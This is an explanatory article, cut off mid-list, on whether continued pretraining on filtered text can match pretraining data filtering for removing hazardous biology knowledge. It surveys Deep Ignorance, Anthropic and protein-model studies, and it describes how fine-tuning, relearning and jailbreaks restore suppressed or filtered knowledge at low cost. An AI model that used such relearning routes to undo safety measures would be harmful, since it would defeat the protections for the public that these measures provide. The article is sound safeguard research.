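# Can continued pretraining on filtered text stand in for filtering the pretraining data?

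## What is filtered continued pretraining, and what is it meant to replace?

Filtered continued pretraining is a proposed way to remove a language model's knowledge of a topic, such as dangerous virology or chemical weapons, after its main training. A developer takes a base model (one that predicts text and has not yet been trained to be an assistant) and trains it further on ordinary text that contains no documents on the topic. The aim is a model much like one trained without such documents from the start.

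The method would replace filtering from scratch, in which the developer removes a topic's documents from the corpus and then trains a new model on the rest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at the AI company Anthropic with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, because an attacker can train away many of the safeguards that developers add late. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, observe that attackers can rapidly undo unlearning applied after pretraining, while filtering the corpus holds up better. But every new topic or change to the filter requires another full training run. If it worked, continuing from an existing model would cost a small fraction as much.

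### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes in a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})$ for the probability that the model gives to the token that really does follow the first $k$. Training then looks for weights that make the following quantity small, in the notation of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026):

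$$L_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:k+1}\sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})\right]$$

Here $D$ is the training corpus, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and the whole quantity is the cross-entropy loss. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69; at 0.01 it is about 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. A low loss on virology papers means that the model predicts them well, which is a large part of what people mean when they say it knows some virology.

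Training lowers the loss in small steps. The computer runs a batch of text through the model and works out, for each weight, how the loss on that batch would change if the weight moved slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. Every weight then moves a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (Optimizers used in practice, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients, but the idea is the same.)

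Developers vary the learning rate during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough public study of filtering from scratch, used batches of about 4.2 million tokens for 119,209 steps in its main pretraining run. The learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 1% of steps, then fell along a cosine curve to a twenty-fifth of that. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for the decay, which is that large steps can move the weights away from a good solution once they are near it, while smaller steps reduce the noise from estimating the gradient on one batch at a time.

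### The order of the stages

Training proceeds in stages, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, mostly from the web. Midtraining, also known as annealing, comes next. The developer raises the learning rate again, lets it decay, and trains on selected material such as mathematics, code, scientific papers and question-and-answer pairs. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the objective is still next-token prediction. The objective changes only in post-training, which uses example conversations, human or automated preferences and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant.

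Pretraining uses far more data than the stages that follow it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion from long documents before post-training began. The whole schedule for the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, the Nvidia processors common in AI data centres, and midtraining took about a day and a half of that time.

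Continued pretraining means resuming next-token training on a model that has already finished pretraining, and possibly later stages of training too. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure at Nvidia, which is to choose a mix of data and a learning-rate schedule, then train the existing model further in the hope of improving it. The aim was to avoid the cost of retraining from scratch every few months, which almost no one can afford.

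Researchers don't agree on how midtraining relates to continued pretraining. *ZGCM-1* (2026) defines midtraining as a kind of continued pretraining ("capability-oriented continued pre-training"). Tu and colleagues distinguish the two: midtraining is a planned part of building the original model and keeps the learning-rate dynamics and some of the data from earlier training, while continued pretraining comes later and may keep neither. This matters for filtering because a developer who filters at midtraining still controls the whole training process, whereas someone who downloads a finished base model has to start with the model as it is.

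In filtered continued pretraining, the model has to forget one topic while keeping everything else. Much of the usual practice of continued pretraining is meant to prevent forgetting. Parmar and colleagues treat the loss of earlier knowledge as the main hazard, and *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) lists the standard precautions against it, including replay (mixing in text from the earlier training) and careful rewarming (raising the learning rate again after it has decayed).

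### The two procedures side by side

Let $D$ now stand for everything that the base model trained on, midtraining text included. A filter splits it into two parts with no overlap: $F$, the documents on the removed topic, and $R$, the retained text. Papers on unlearning, the family of techniques for deleting knowledge from a trained model, call these the forget set and the retain set. If $F$ makes up a share $f$ of the tokens, the loss on the full corpus is a weighted average of the losses on the two parts:

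$$L_D(\theta) = (1-f)\,L_R(\theta) + f\,L_F(\theta)$$

Filtering from scratch starts from random weights and trains on $R$ alone, so the second term never plays any part. Filtered continued pretraining starts from weights that came out of training on $D$, with both terms in force, and drops the second term from then on:

$$\theta_{\text{scratch}} = \text{Train}(\theta_{\text{random}}, R)$$

$$\theta_{\text{continued}} = \text{Train}\big(\text{Train}(\theta_{\text{random}}, D),\, R\big)$$

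A fair comparison also has to hold the amount of training fixed. O'Brien and colleagues made up for the documents they removed by repeating some of those they kept, so the filtered and unfiltered models both trained on 550 billion tokens. Otherwise, a filtered model could do worse on the topic just because it had trained less.

The second run rarely covers the whole of $R$. It uses a sample, or fresh text that has been through the same filter. For many open-weight models, outsiders cannot train on all of $R$ or say exactly which documents make up $F$, because the developer publishes the final weights but keeps the corpus private. Ettinger and colleagues also release their data and intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can run the exact version. A downloaded model may also lack the internal averages that an optimizer such as Adam builds up during training. This matters less, because Parmar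 and colleagues found a negligible difference in accuracy between restoring those averages and starting them afresh.

Continued pretraining requires choosing a learning rate. Parmar and colleagues resume at the low value where pretraining stopped and decay to a hundredth of that value. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, raise the rate to three quarters of its original peak before decaying it to zero. Both count as continued pretraining, though the second changes the weights in much larger steps.

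### Removed, suppressed or untouched

The natural comparison for $\theta_{\text{continued}}$ is $\theta_{\text{scratch}}$, the never-exposed model. Comparing it only with the base model it came from would show whether it had changed, but not how close it had come to $\theta_{\text{scratch}}$. Testing it on the topic straight after training is not enough either, because a model can fail to produce knowledge that its weights still hold. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper by quoting Jain and colleagues, who describe fine-tuning as putting a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain largely unchanged and can be revived with a little more training.

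The comparison needs a second measurement, the relearning test, which briefly trains both models on the removed topic and measures how fast each one improves. If the continued model reaches the same performance with less training, the fraction of the other model's training that it avoids is called savings. Together, the two measurements distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Performance on the topic after the run | Relearning |
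|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | As low as the never-exposed model's | No faster than the never-exposed model |
| Knowledge suppressed | Low | Clearly faster than the never-exposed model |
| Knowledge untouched | About as high as the base model's | Little or nothing to relearn |

Real results may well fall between the rows, because a topic consists of thousands of separate facts and skills, and a run could remove some obscure ones while leaving the common ones intact.

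The difference between removal and suppression matters more when a model's weights are open, because anyone who wants the knowledge back can run the relearning test as an attack. Suppression might be good enough for a company that keeps its weights private and monitors how people use the model, although *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that adversaries can use jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) as well as fine-tuning to draw out capabilities left in a base model.

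### The cost argument

The case for continuing an old model is almost entirely about money and time. The compute that a training run needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters $P$ times the number of tokens $N$. O'Brien and colleagues measured a constant of 8.32 on their own hardware, somewhat above the textbook value of 6, mainly because their setup repeated some calculations to save memory. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens this gives

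$$C = 8.32\,PN = 8.32 \times (6.86\times 10^{9}) \times (5.5\times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14\times 10^{22}$$

floating-point operations, or about five days on 128 H100s. Tice and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same number of tokens and put a complete run at roughly 20,000 H100 hours, or about 35,000 US dollars.

One billion more tokens is 1/550 of that, or a little under 0.2%. Based on the 20,000-hour figure, training on them would take about 36 processor-hours and cost perhaps 64 dollars. A cluster of 128 processors would finish in less than twenty minutes. This estimate is, if anything, too high, because the 20,000 hours include post-training. O'Brien and colleagues count 15,632 hours for the base model alone, which would lower the estimate to about 28 processor-hours.

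The saving depends on the run being short, as scaling the same 20,000 hours to other lengths makes plain:

| Further training | Tokens | Share of a 550-billion-token run | Approximate H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, as in Tice and colleagues | 1 billion | 0.18% | 36 |
| As long as the midtraining stage in O'Brien and colleagues | 50 billion | 9% | 1,800 |
| As long as the main experiments in Parmar and colleagues | 300 billion | 55% | 10,900 |

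Some continued pretraining runs are even longer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports using 1.27 trillion tokens to improve a model's Indian languages, more than twice the entire training of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If forgetting a topic took that much text, there would be little point in starting from an old model of that size. Continued pretraining could save proportionally more for a model with a much longer first run. A billion tokens, for example, is less than 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining.

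Both methods also need compute for the filter. O'Brien and colleagues developed theirs by generating training examples with a larger model and fitting a classifier to them, which by their figures took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations. That is well under 1% of a full training run, but around three times the compute for a billion tokens of continued pretraining. In a very short run, the filter could therefore take more compute than the training.

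A method that takes little compute would be useful for research even if nobody released the resulting models. Someone choosing between ten filters could try each on an existing base model, then do a full pretraining run with only the best one. Developers already choose midtraining data in a similar way, using short trial runs called microanneals, which Tu and colleagues describe. This use is less demanding because the short runs would only have to rank the filters correctly. Another option is to train a small model from scratch, which can produce a true never-exposed model. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a full pretraining run for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took only 790 processor-hours.

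### Taking documents out and putting them in

Filtering is a subtractive intervention because it removes documents from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on dual-use biology, meaning research with both medical and military applications, and the resulting models stayed hard to retrain on the subject. An additive intervention puts documents in. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well, and in one experiment they used these documents as a late fix that required little compute. They took a model that had finished midtraining and trained it on one billion more tokens, half from the synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. This took about 240 gradient steps, compared with some 131,000 in the original training, and substantially changed the model's choices in test scenarios.

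These two experiments are not enough to conclude that a late run can do everything filtering from scratch does, because they differ in what they target as well as in whether they add or remove documents. O'Brien and colleagues targeted knowledge, while Tice and colleagues targeted a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way. A disposition may be easier to shift by either method.

Still, removing documents should be harder to imitate with continued pretraining than adding them. A late run can add new documents much as an early one would, because the base model has not seen them before. But the base model has already trained on $F$ among trillions of tokens, and leaving $F$ out of the next billion does not undo that training.

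## What does filtering before training achieve?

Filtered continued pretraining has to reproduce the effect of filtering from scratch, and O'Brien and colleagues provide the best public measurements of that effect. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in their data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in midtraining. One model was trained on all the data, and the others on filtered versions of both stages.

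### How the filter worked

The removed topic was what the authors call biothreat proxy knowledge, biology that is fairly harmless itself but needed before attempting something dangerous. In practice, the topic is defined by a public benchmark, WMDP-Bio. Subject experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, and its makers also released 24,453 scientific papers on the topic and 66,360 on general biology.

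The filter's first stage is a blocklist. O'Brien and colleagues used a large language model to extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing from about 15,000 papers on the topic. They kept a term only if papers on the topic accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. About nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus with no further check. Searching for fixed strings takes almost no compute, so the method is practical for a corpus of more than 400 million documents.

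The second stage is a small text classifier that checks whether each document the blocklist caught is actually about the topic. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because the expert labels covered only scientific papers, the team had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would also recognise the topic outside journals.

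O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter leaves out the second stage and deletes everything the blocklist catches, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. They preferred deleting too much to missing relevant documents. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on the topic, but more than half of what it flagged was about something else. A few relevant documents must still have slipped through, so the strongly filtered model is close to a never-exposed model but not quite equivalent.

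### What the filtered model no longer knew

Models can guess many WMDP-Bio answers without knowing any biology, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stricter versions. The robust version drops questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the cloze version, the model sees each option separately, and its answer is the one it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

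| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.75% | 55.90% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

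On the cloze questions, the filtered model does no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model beats chance by 17.97 points, and filtering removes 7.60 of those points, or 42%, leaving the filtered model about ten points above chance. The remaining points could come from documents that the filter missed, inferences from the general biology that stayed in the data, or skill at multiple-choice tests, but these scores are not enough to determine which.

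Performance elsewhere fell only slightly. The MMLU score dropped by 1.7 points, and a variant that used the classifier on the midtraining data avoided nearly all of that loss. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing about a tenth of the training documents left performance on most benchmarks about the same.

The unfiltered model knew little about the topic. O'Brien and colleagues had only enough budget to train until their models passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a fairly weak model from learning a modest amount of specialist biology.

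Circuit breaking did about as well on these tests and takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data. It trains a small set of added weights on a finished model so that text on the unwanted topic no longer produces its usual internal activity, while other text still does. Applied to the unfiltered model, it gave slightly lower scores than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher ones on the cloze questions. Anyone who tested the models only at this point would have little reason to filter the data and train from scratch.

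### Further training on the topic and off it

Filtering held up better than circuit breaking when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. They trained for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) on the WMDP papers about the removed topic, and repeated the test four times with two kinds of fine-tuning. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. The filtered models also improved, but at the end they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards applied after pretraining had typically lasted a few hundred steps at most, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

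The run was still short, at 305 million tokens, or 0.06% of the number the models had been trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That is probably too low for a full reversal, since the run they priced did not fully reverse the effect of filtering. But O'Brien and colleagues agree that compute is not a real obstacle. They expect good training data to be the scarce resource, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also use the term "tamper resistance" instead of "robustness", because they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

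A second test used Wikipedia text with no particular connection to the topic. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change, but the circuit-broken models quickly recovered what they had seemed to lose, although the text contained none of the relevant biology.

This result is a problem for filtered continued pretraining, which consists only of training on unrelated text, because such training brought suppressed knowledge back here. The result does not predict what would happen to an ordinary base model, which has no suppression to undo. But a developer who first suppressed a topic and then continued training on filtered text could revive the model's knowledge of it.

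### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered, and gave both the same number of documents by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. The filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each score. They describe this as a 33% relative reduction, which counts only the accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

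$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67$$

The filtered model lost one third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Without the adjustment for guessing, accuracy fell by 2.9 points, or about 9% of its original value. Because the unfiltered model scored close to chance, small errors in the scores have a large effect on the one-third figure. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the reduction could be anywhere from about 28% to 39%. The same calculation gives 42% for the strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so the two studies roughly agree. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. They did not try to train the removed knowledge back in.

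Chen and colleagues built six kinds of filter and scored all but one of them, a simple search for harmful names, on synthetic documents labelled harmful or harmless. A large model following written instructions did best, slightly ahead of a small model trained on labelled examples. But when they used the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions, a language model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A filter's accuracy as a classifier is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a trained model, and developers have to train a model to measure that effect, which strengthens the case for trial runs that use little compute.

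### Does the effect survive in larger models?

Several studies from 2026 find that filtering works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, it estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At the largest size, the model trained with whole documents removed had used about 30 times as much compute as its unfiltered equivalent would need. When individual medical words and phrases were removed wherever they appeared, the ratio was more than 7,000. Both ratios grew with model size. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* also concludes that data filtering scales favourably, based on experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters.

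A model can recover quickly even when filtering has made its predictions much worse. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model of about a billion parameters. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, the model predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. That is far less text than the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but the two amounts are not directly comparable, because predicting the next word of an article is a different task from answering exam questions about it.

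Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result from OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They compared gpt-oss, an open-weight model for which the company had filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets, with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained on the full biology datasets. They first trained both models to stop refusing questions. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did not. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that this was hard to reconcile with his own team's findings and Anthropic's.

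Part of the explanation may be that halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than removing it. A model that reads half of the papers on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data as comparing matched pairs can. Still, the result suggests that mildly filtering a strong model's training data may have no measurable effect.

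### Models of genes and proteins

Some models learn from biological sequences much as language models learn from text. Their developers often release the weights, and filtering the training data is the usual safeguard. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well this safeguard works.

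In some cases, the effect of filtering hardly survived further training. After 50 steps on related viruses, which took less than an hour on one processor, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. Further training helped much less with more distantly related viruses. In one case, 1,000 steps closed only part of the gap, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

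In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson also found signs of the knowledge in the original model. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to laboratory measurements of viral mutations. The probe predicted the effects of other mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. They take this to mean that the model had some of the knowledge all along. But the probe itself learned from 5,600 labelled mutations, and the genomes left in the training data may teach general biology that also applies to viruses. Wei and colleagues add that Evo 2's predictions remain too unreliable for easy misuse, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and measured effects.

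Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they could not tell how much filtering had reduced the model's performance. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison for protein models by training matched versions from scratch, with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap on viral proteins widened with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

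Training on the withheld proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing time. Larger models cost more to restore, so cost might become a substantial barrier for much larger ones, but it was low at every size in the study. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so obtaining the data was not an obstacle either.

These findings conflict with *Deep Ignorance* less than they appear to. Maiwald and colleagues' models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of their original training total. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 0.06%. With a longer run, the language models might well have recovered too.

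Harmless further training also affected the protein models differently. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only, it made up 63% of its original deficit in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model gained from the same training and stayed ahead, so the filter still had some effect. Retained data can therefore sometimes help a model with a removed topic, despite the result of the Wikipedia test. Whether it helps probably depends on how much the retained data and the removed topic have in common.

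### Information that arrives in the prompt

Filtering controls what a model stores in its weights but has little effect on how well it can use a document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed topic. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models came close to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the prompt, and adding it to a filtered model gave the best overall protection. Every combination tested failed when the researchers both trained the model on the topic and supplied the abstract.

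A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by letting only vetted scientists search a database. Nobody can enforce that restriction on an open-weight model. Filtered continued pretraining would have the same limitation even if it removed a topic completely.

### The dispute over frontier models

In early 2026, an Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against misuse publicly explained why the company decided not to rely on filtering to prevent misuse involving chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had made little difference to what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with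 search tools. Anthropic preferred to screen users' questions and the model's answers with classifiers, which it can update when someone finds a new way around them.

O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the account but thought it gave too little detail to settle much. He asked whether Anthropic had run full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how sophisticated its filters were, and whether its tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks. He also asked what had replaced the removed documents. In his own work, adding general biology text had restored most of the harmless knowledge lost to filtering.

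His main counterproposal was to make two models from one filtered base. Most people would use the filtered model, and the developer would train a second copy on the withheld text for registered specialists. This reverses filtered continued pretraining, since it starts with a model that lacks the topic and adds it. The relearning results suggest that adding it would take little training.

Much of the disagreement depends on who controls the weights. A company that serves its model through its own systems can monitor every request, and a filter that removes a third of the model's measurable knowledge adds little protection beyond that. Developers can't monitor requests this way when the weights are public, so the filter matters more. The argument about search tools applies to both cases, but more strongly to private models, because their developers can monitor what the tools retrieve.

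Other forum users objected that a sufficiently capable model could work out the missing knowledge from general science. The experiments so far show no sign of this, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. But the largest models tested had 5 billion parameters, and the experiments mostly measured how well models predict text, so they provide little evidence about a frontier model that can reason about a problem for hours.

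Later in 2026, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* accepted the benefits of filtering but called it "a blunt instrument", because each combination of permitted topics needs its own training run. Anthropic supported research with the company AE Studio on an alternative that adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive topic. Training on text about that topic changes only the matching group, which the developer can delete afterwards. At seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as never having trained on the topic, and the knowledge was about as hard to train back in. An unlearning method applied after training only suppressed the knowledge. The new method has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't be used on a finished base model. Anthropic also concedes that some dangerous knowledge may be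 too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

O'Brien has since become more cautious about filtering. In a blog post, he worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution for open-weight models, and predicted that even aggressive filtering would stop working as models become more capable.

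## How can removed knowledge be told from hidden knowledge?

A model can score close to chance on a topic and still hold nearly everything it learned about it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Łucki and colleagues, who applied RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) to a model that had answered 64.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. This widely used method retrains part of a finished model so that text on the unwanted topic produces random internal activity, while other text (the retain set) produces its usual activity. Accuracy fell to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It rose to 62.4% after the researchers trained the model on five examples from the retain set. Five examples could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge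 must have stayed in the weights.

A test score measures only how a model responds to one kind of prompt. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks forgetting in three levels, from lowest to highest: the model stops producing the content, its internal traces of the content weaken, or it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the data. According to the survey, most gradient-based unlearning methods reach only the lowest level. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that as the weights moved in a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one, word-for-word recall faded before the ability to answer questions about the same content. A model can therefore pass a test for recited passages while it can still answer questions about them.

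### What would an ignorant model score?

To judge whether a score is low, a tester needs to know what a model without the knowledge would score. Researchers have used at least five baselines for this, four of which take much less compute than training a model that was never exposed to the knowledge.

Chance accuracy is the simplest baseline. It needs no second model, but it corrects only for lucky guesses, and models that lack the knowledge often beat it. O'Brien and colleagues showed three strong language models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions, and the models still picked the right option 50% to 55% of the time. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right. On those questions, the team's own unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered one 49%. On the other 868, the scores were about 43% and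 35%. Filtering therefore looked about three times as effective on the guessable questions, perhaps because ruling out an implausible option takes some biology as well as skill at tests.

Even on the harder questions, the filtered model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who kept training until the score fell to chance would therefore be setting a stricter standard than filtering from scratch met. Because of sampling error, a model that only guessed would usually score between 22% and 28% on 868 questions. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether a filtered model did worse only because it had seen fewer exam questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Each gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

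On running text, a model performing at chance would spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 possible tokens, its loss would be $\ln(100{,}000)\approx 11.5$. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a loss of 10.73 on medical articles after applying RMU, about three times the loss of a model trained with medical words removed. Real ignorance raises the loss much less, because most of a medical article is ordinary English. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-parameter models, filtering out medical documents raised the loss on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, by 0.21, while RMU raised it by 4.05. As a geometric average, the filtered model gave the correct token about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, and the RMU model gave it less than 2%.

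A very high loss therefore suggests that something is interfering with the model's predictions, since a model that had never read about medicine would have a lower loss. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) also found this pattern when it compared unlearned models with retrained ones. Methods that push down the probability of unwanted text overshot, and ended up further from the retrained model than gentler methods did. Rathi and Radford's filtered models are an example of actual ignorance. They answered many health questions in fluent English but got them wrong. One blamed botulism on bullying and social media, and another said that the difference between a cold and Covid is the air temperature at which they occur.

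An earlier checkpoint of the same model is a second possible yardstick. It has the same design, and many developers save checkpoints anyway. Glarou and Jaggi used one from 5% of the way through training as a weak predictor of medical text in one of the suppression methods they compared, because models at that stage rely mostly on how often words and short phrases occur. But a checkpoint that early is poor at predicting any text, so its score reflects weak English as well as missing knowledge of the topic. A checkpoint from an ordinary training run has also been trained on some of the documents in question.

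Early checkpoints are more useful for ruling out general weakness. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used them to test selective gradient masking (SGTM), which, like the AE Studio method described earlier, confines a topic to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Their SGTM model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, so it might have relearned the topic slowly only because it was worse at learning in general. To check this, they compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that had the same general loss. In the later stages of relearning, the SGTM model performed much like the matching checkpoint from a weak filter, so its apparent advantage over that filter may have come partly from its general weakness.

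A filtered model can also be compared with a smaller unfiltered one, which is how Rathi and Radford arrived at the compute ratios of 30 and 7,000 in the previous section. Such ratios express a loss difference in units that are easy to grasp, but the two models being matched are quite different. The small unfiltered model was trained on plenty of medical text and is weak at every subject, while the large filtered model is strong at everything except medicine.

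Shilov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by varying only the amount of text on the topic. They trained standard models on all the retained text plus increasing amounts of the forget set, so they could convert any loss into the amount of forget-set text that would give a standard model the same loss. In one test, SGTM had to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model even though 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. The resulting model predicted Spanish as well as a standard model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The same method could show how much a base model seems to have forgotten after continued pretraining on filtered text. But it measures only the model's outputs, so suppression would distort the result just as it distorts a test score.

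Testing on invented facts removes the need to train a comparison model. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of questions and answers about 200 authors who do not exist, so a model released before TOFU cannot have learned about them. Feng and colleagues rewrote TOFU as 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model that predates it, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on held-out questions about the invented authors rose significantly. Since the model could not have remembered the answers, it must have picked up regularities in how the questions and biographies were written. So even when the facts are invented, a model can beat chance without having learned them.

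The bigger limitation is that models usually learn made-up facts during brief fine-tuning, whereas a real topic appears in thousands of documents throughout pretraining and overlaps with neighbouring subjects. A method that erases 200 made-up biographies may therefore have no effect on what a model knows about virology.

Only comparison with a model never exposed to the removed documents directly tests whether knowledge was removed or hidden. That model can also guess from answer options, knows how scientific prose is written, and can infer what general biology allows, so any remaining difference between the two models comes from the removed documents. The never-exposed model may still know the subject, however. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier trained on drawings of shapes. If it is retrained without two of the circles and the only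 star, it still recognises those circles, because other circles remain in the data, but it no longer recognises the star. The comparison is still fair for judging filtered continued pretraining, since filtering from scratch also leaves knowledge that can be learned from the remaining data.

The comparison therefore depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of the documents in their corpus contained no medical tokens, but their document filter flagged just 18%, so most documents that mention medicine in passing stayed in. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of all tokens to catch 99% of medical documents, and a more balanced threshold would have left 15% of those documents in the training data. Models trained on data from these different filters can all loosely be called "never-exposed", but the amount of medical text they were trained on varies considerably.

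The drawback is cost, since developers hope to avoid training a never-exposed model. Researchers can get around this because O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models. They could train the unfiltered model further on filtered text and compare it with the filtered one, paying only for the extra training.

### The relearning test

In practice, the relearning test takes five steps:

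1. Choose documents on the removed topic for training, and set aside others from the same source for scoring. Fix a target score in advance, usually the score of the unfiltered base model.
2. Score the continued model and the never-exposed model before any training on the topic.
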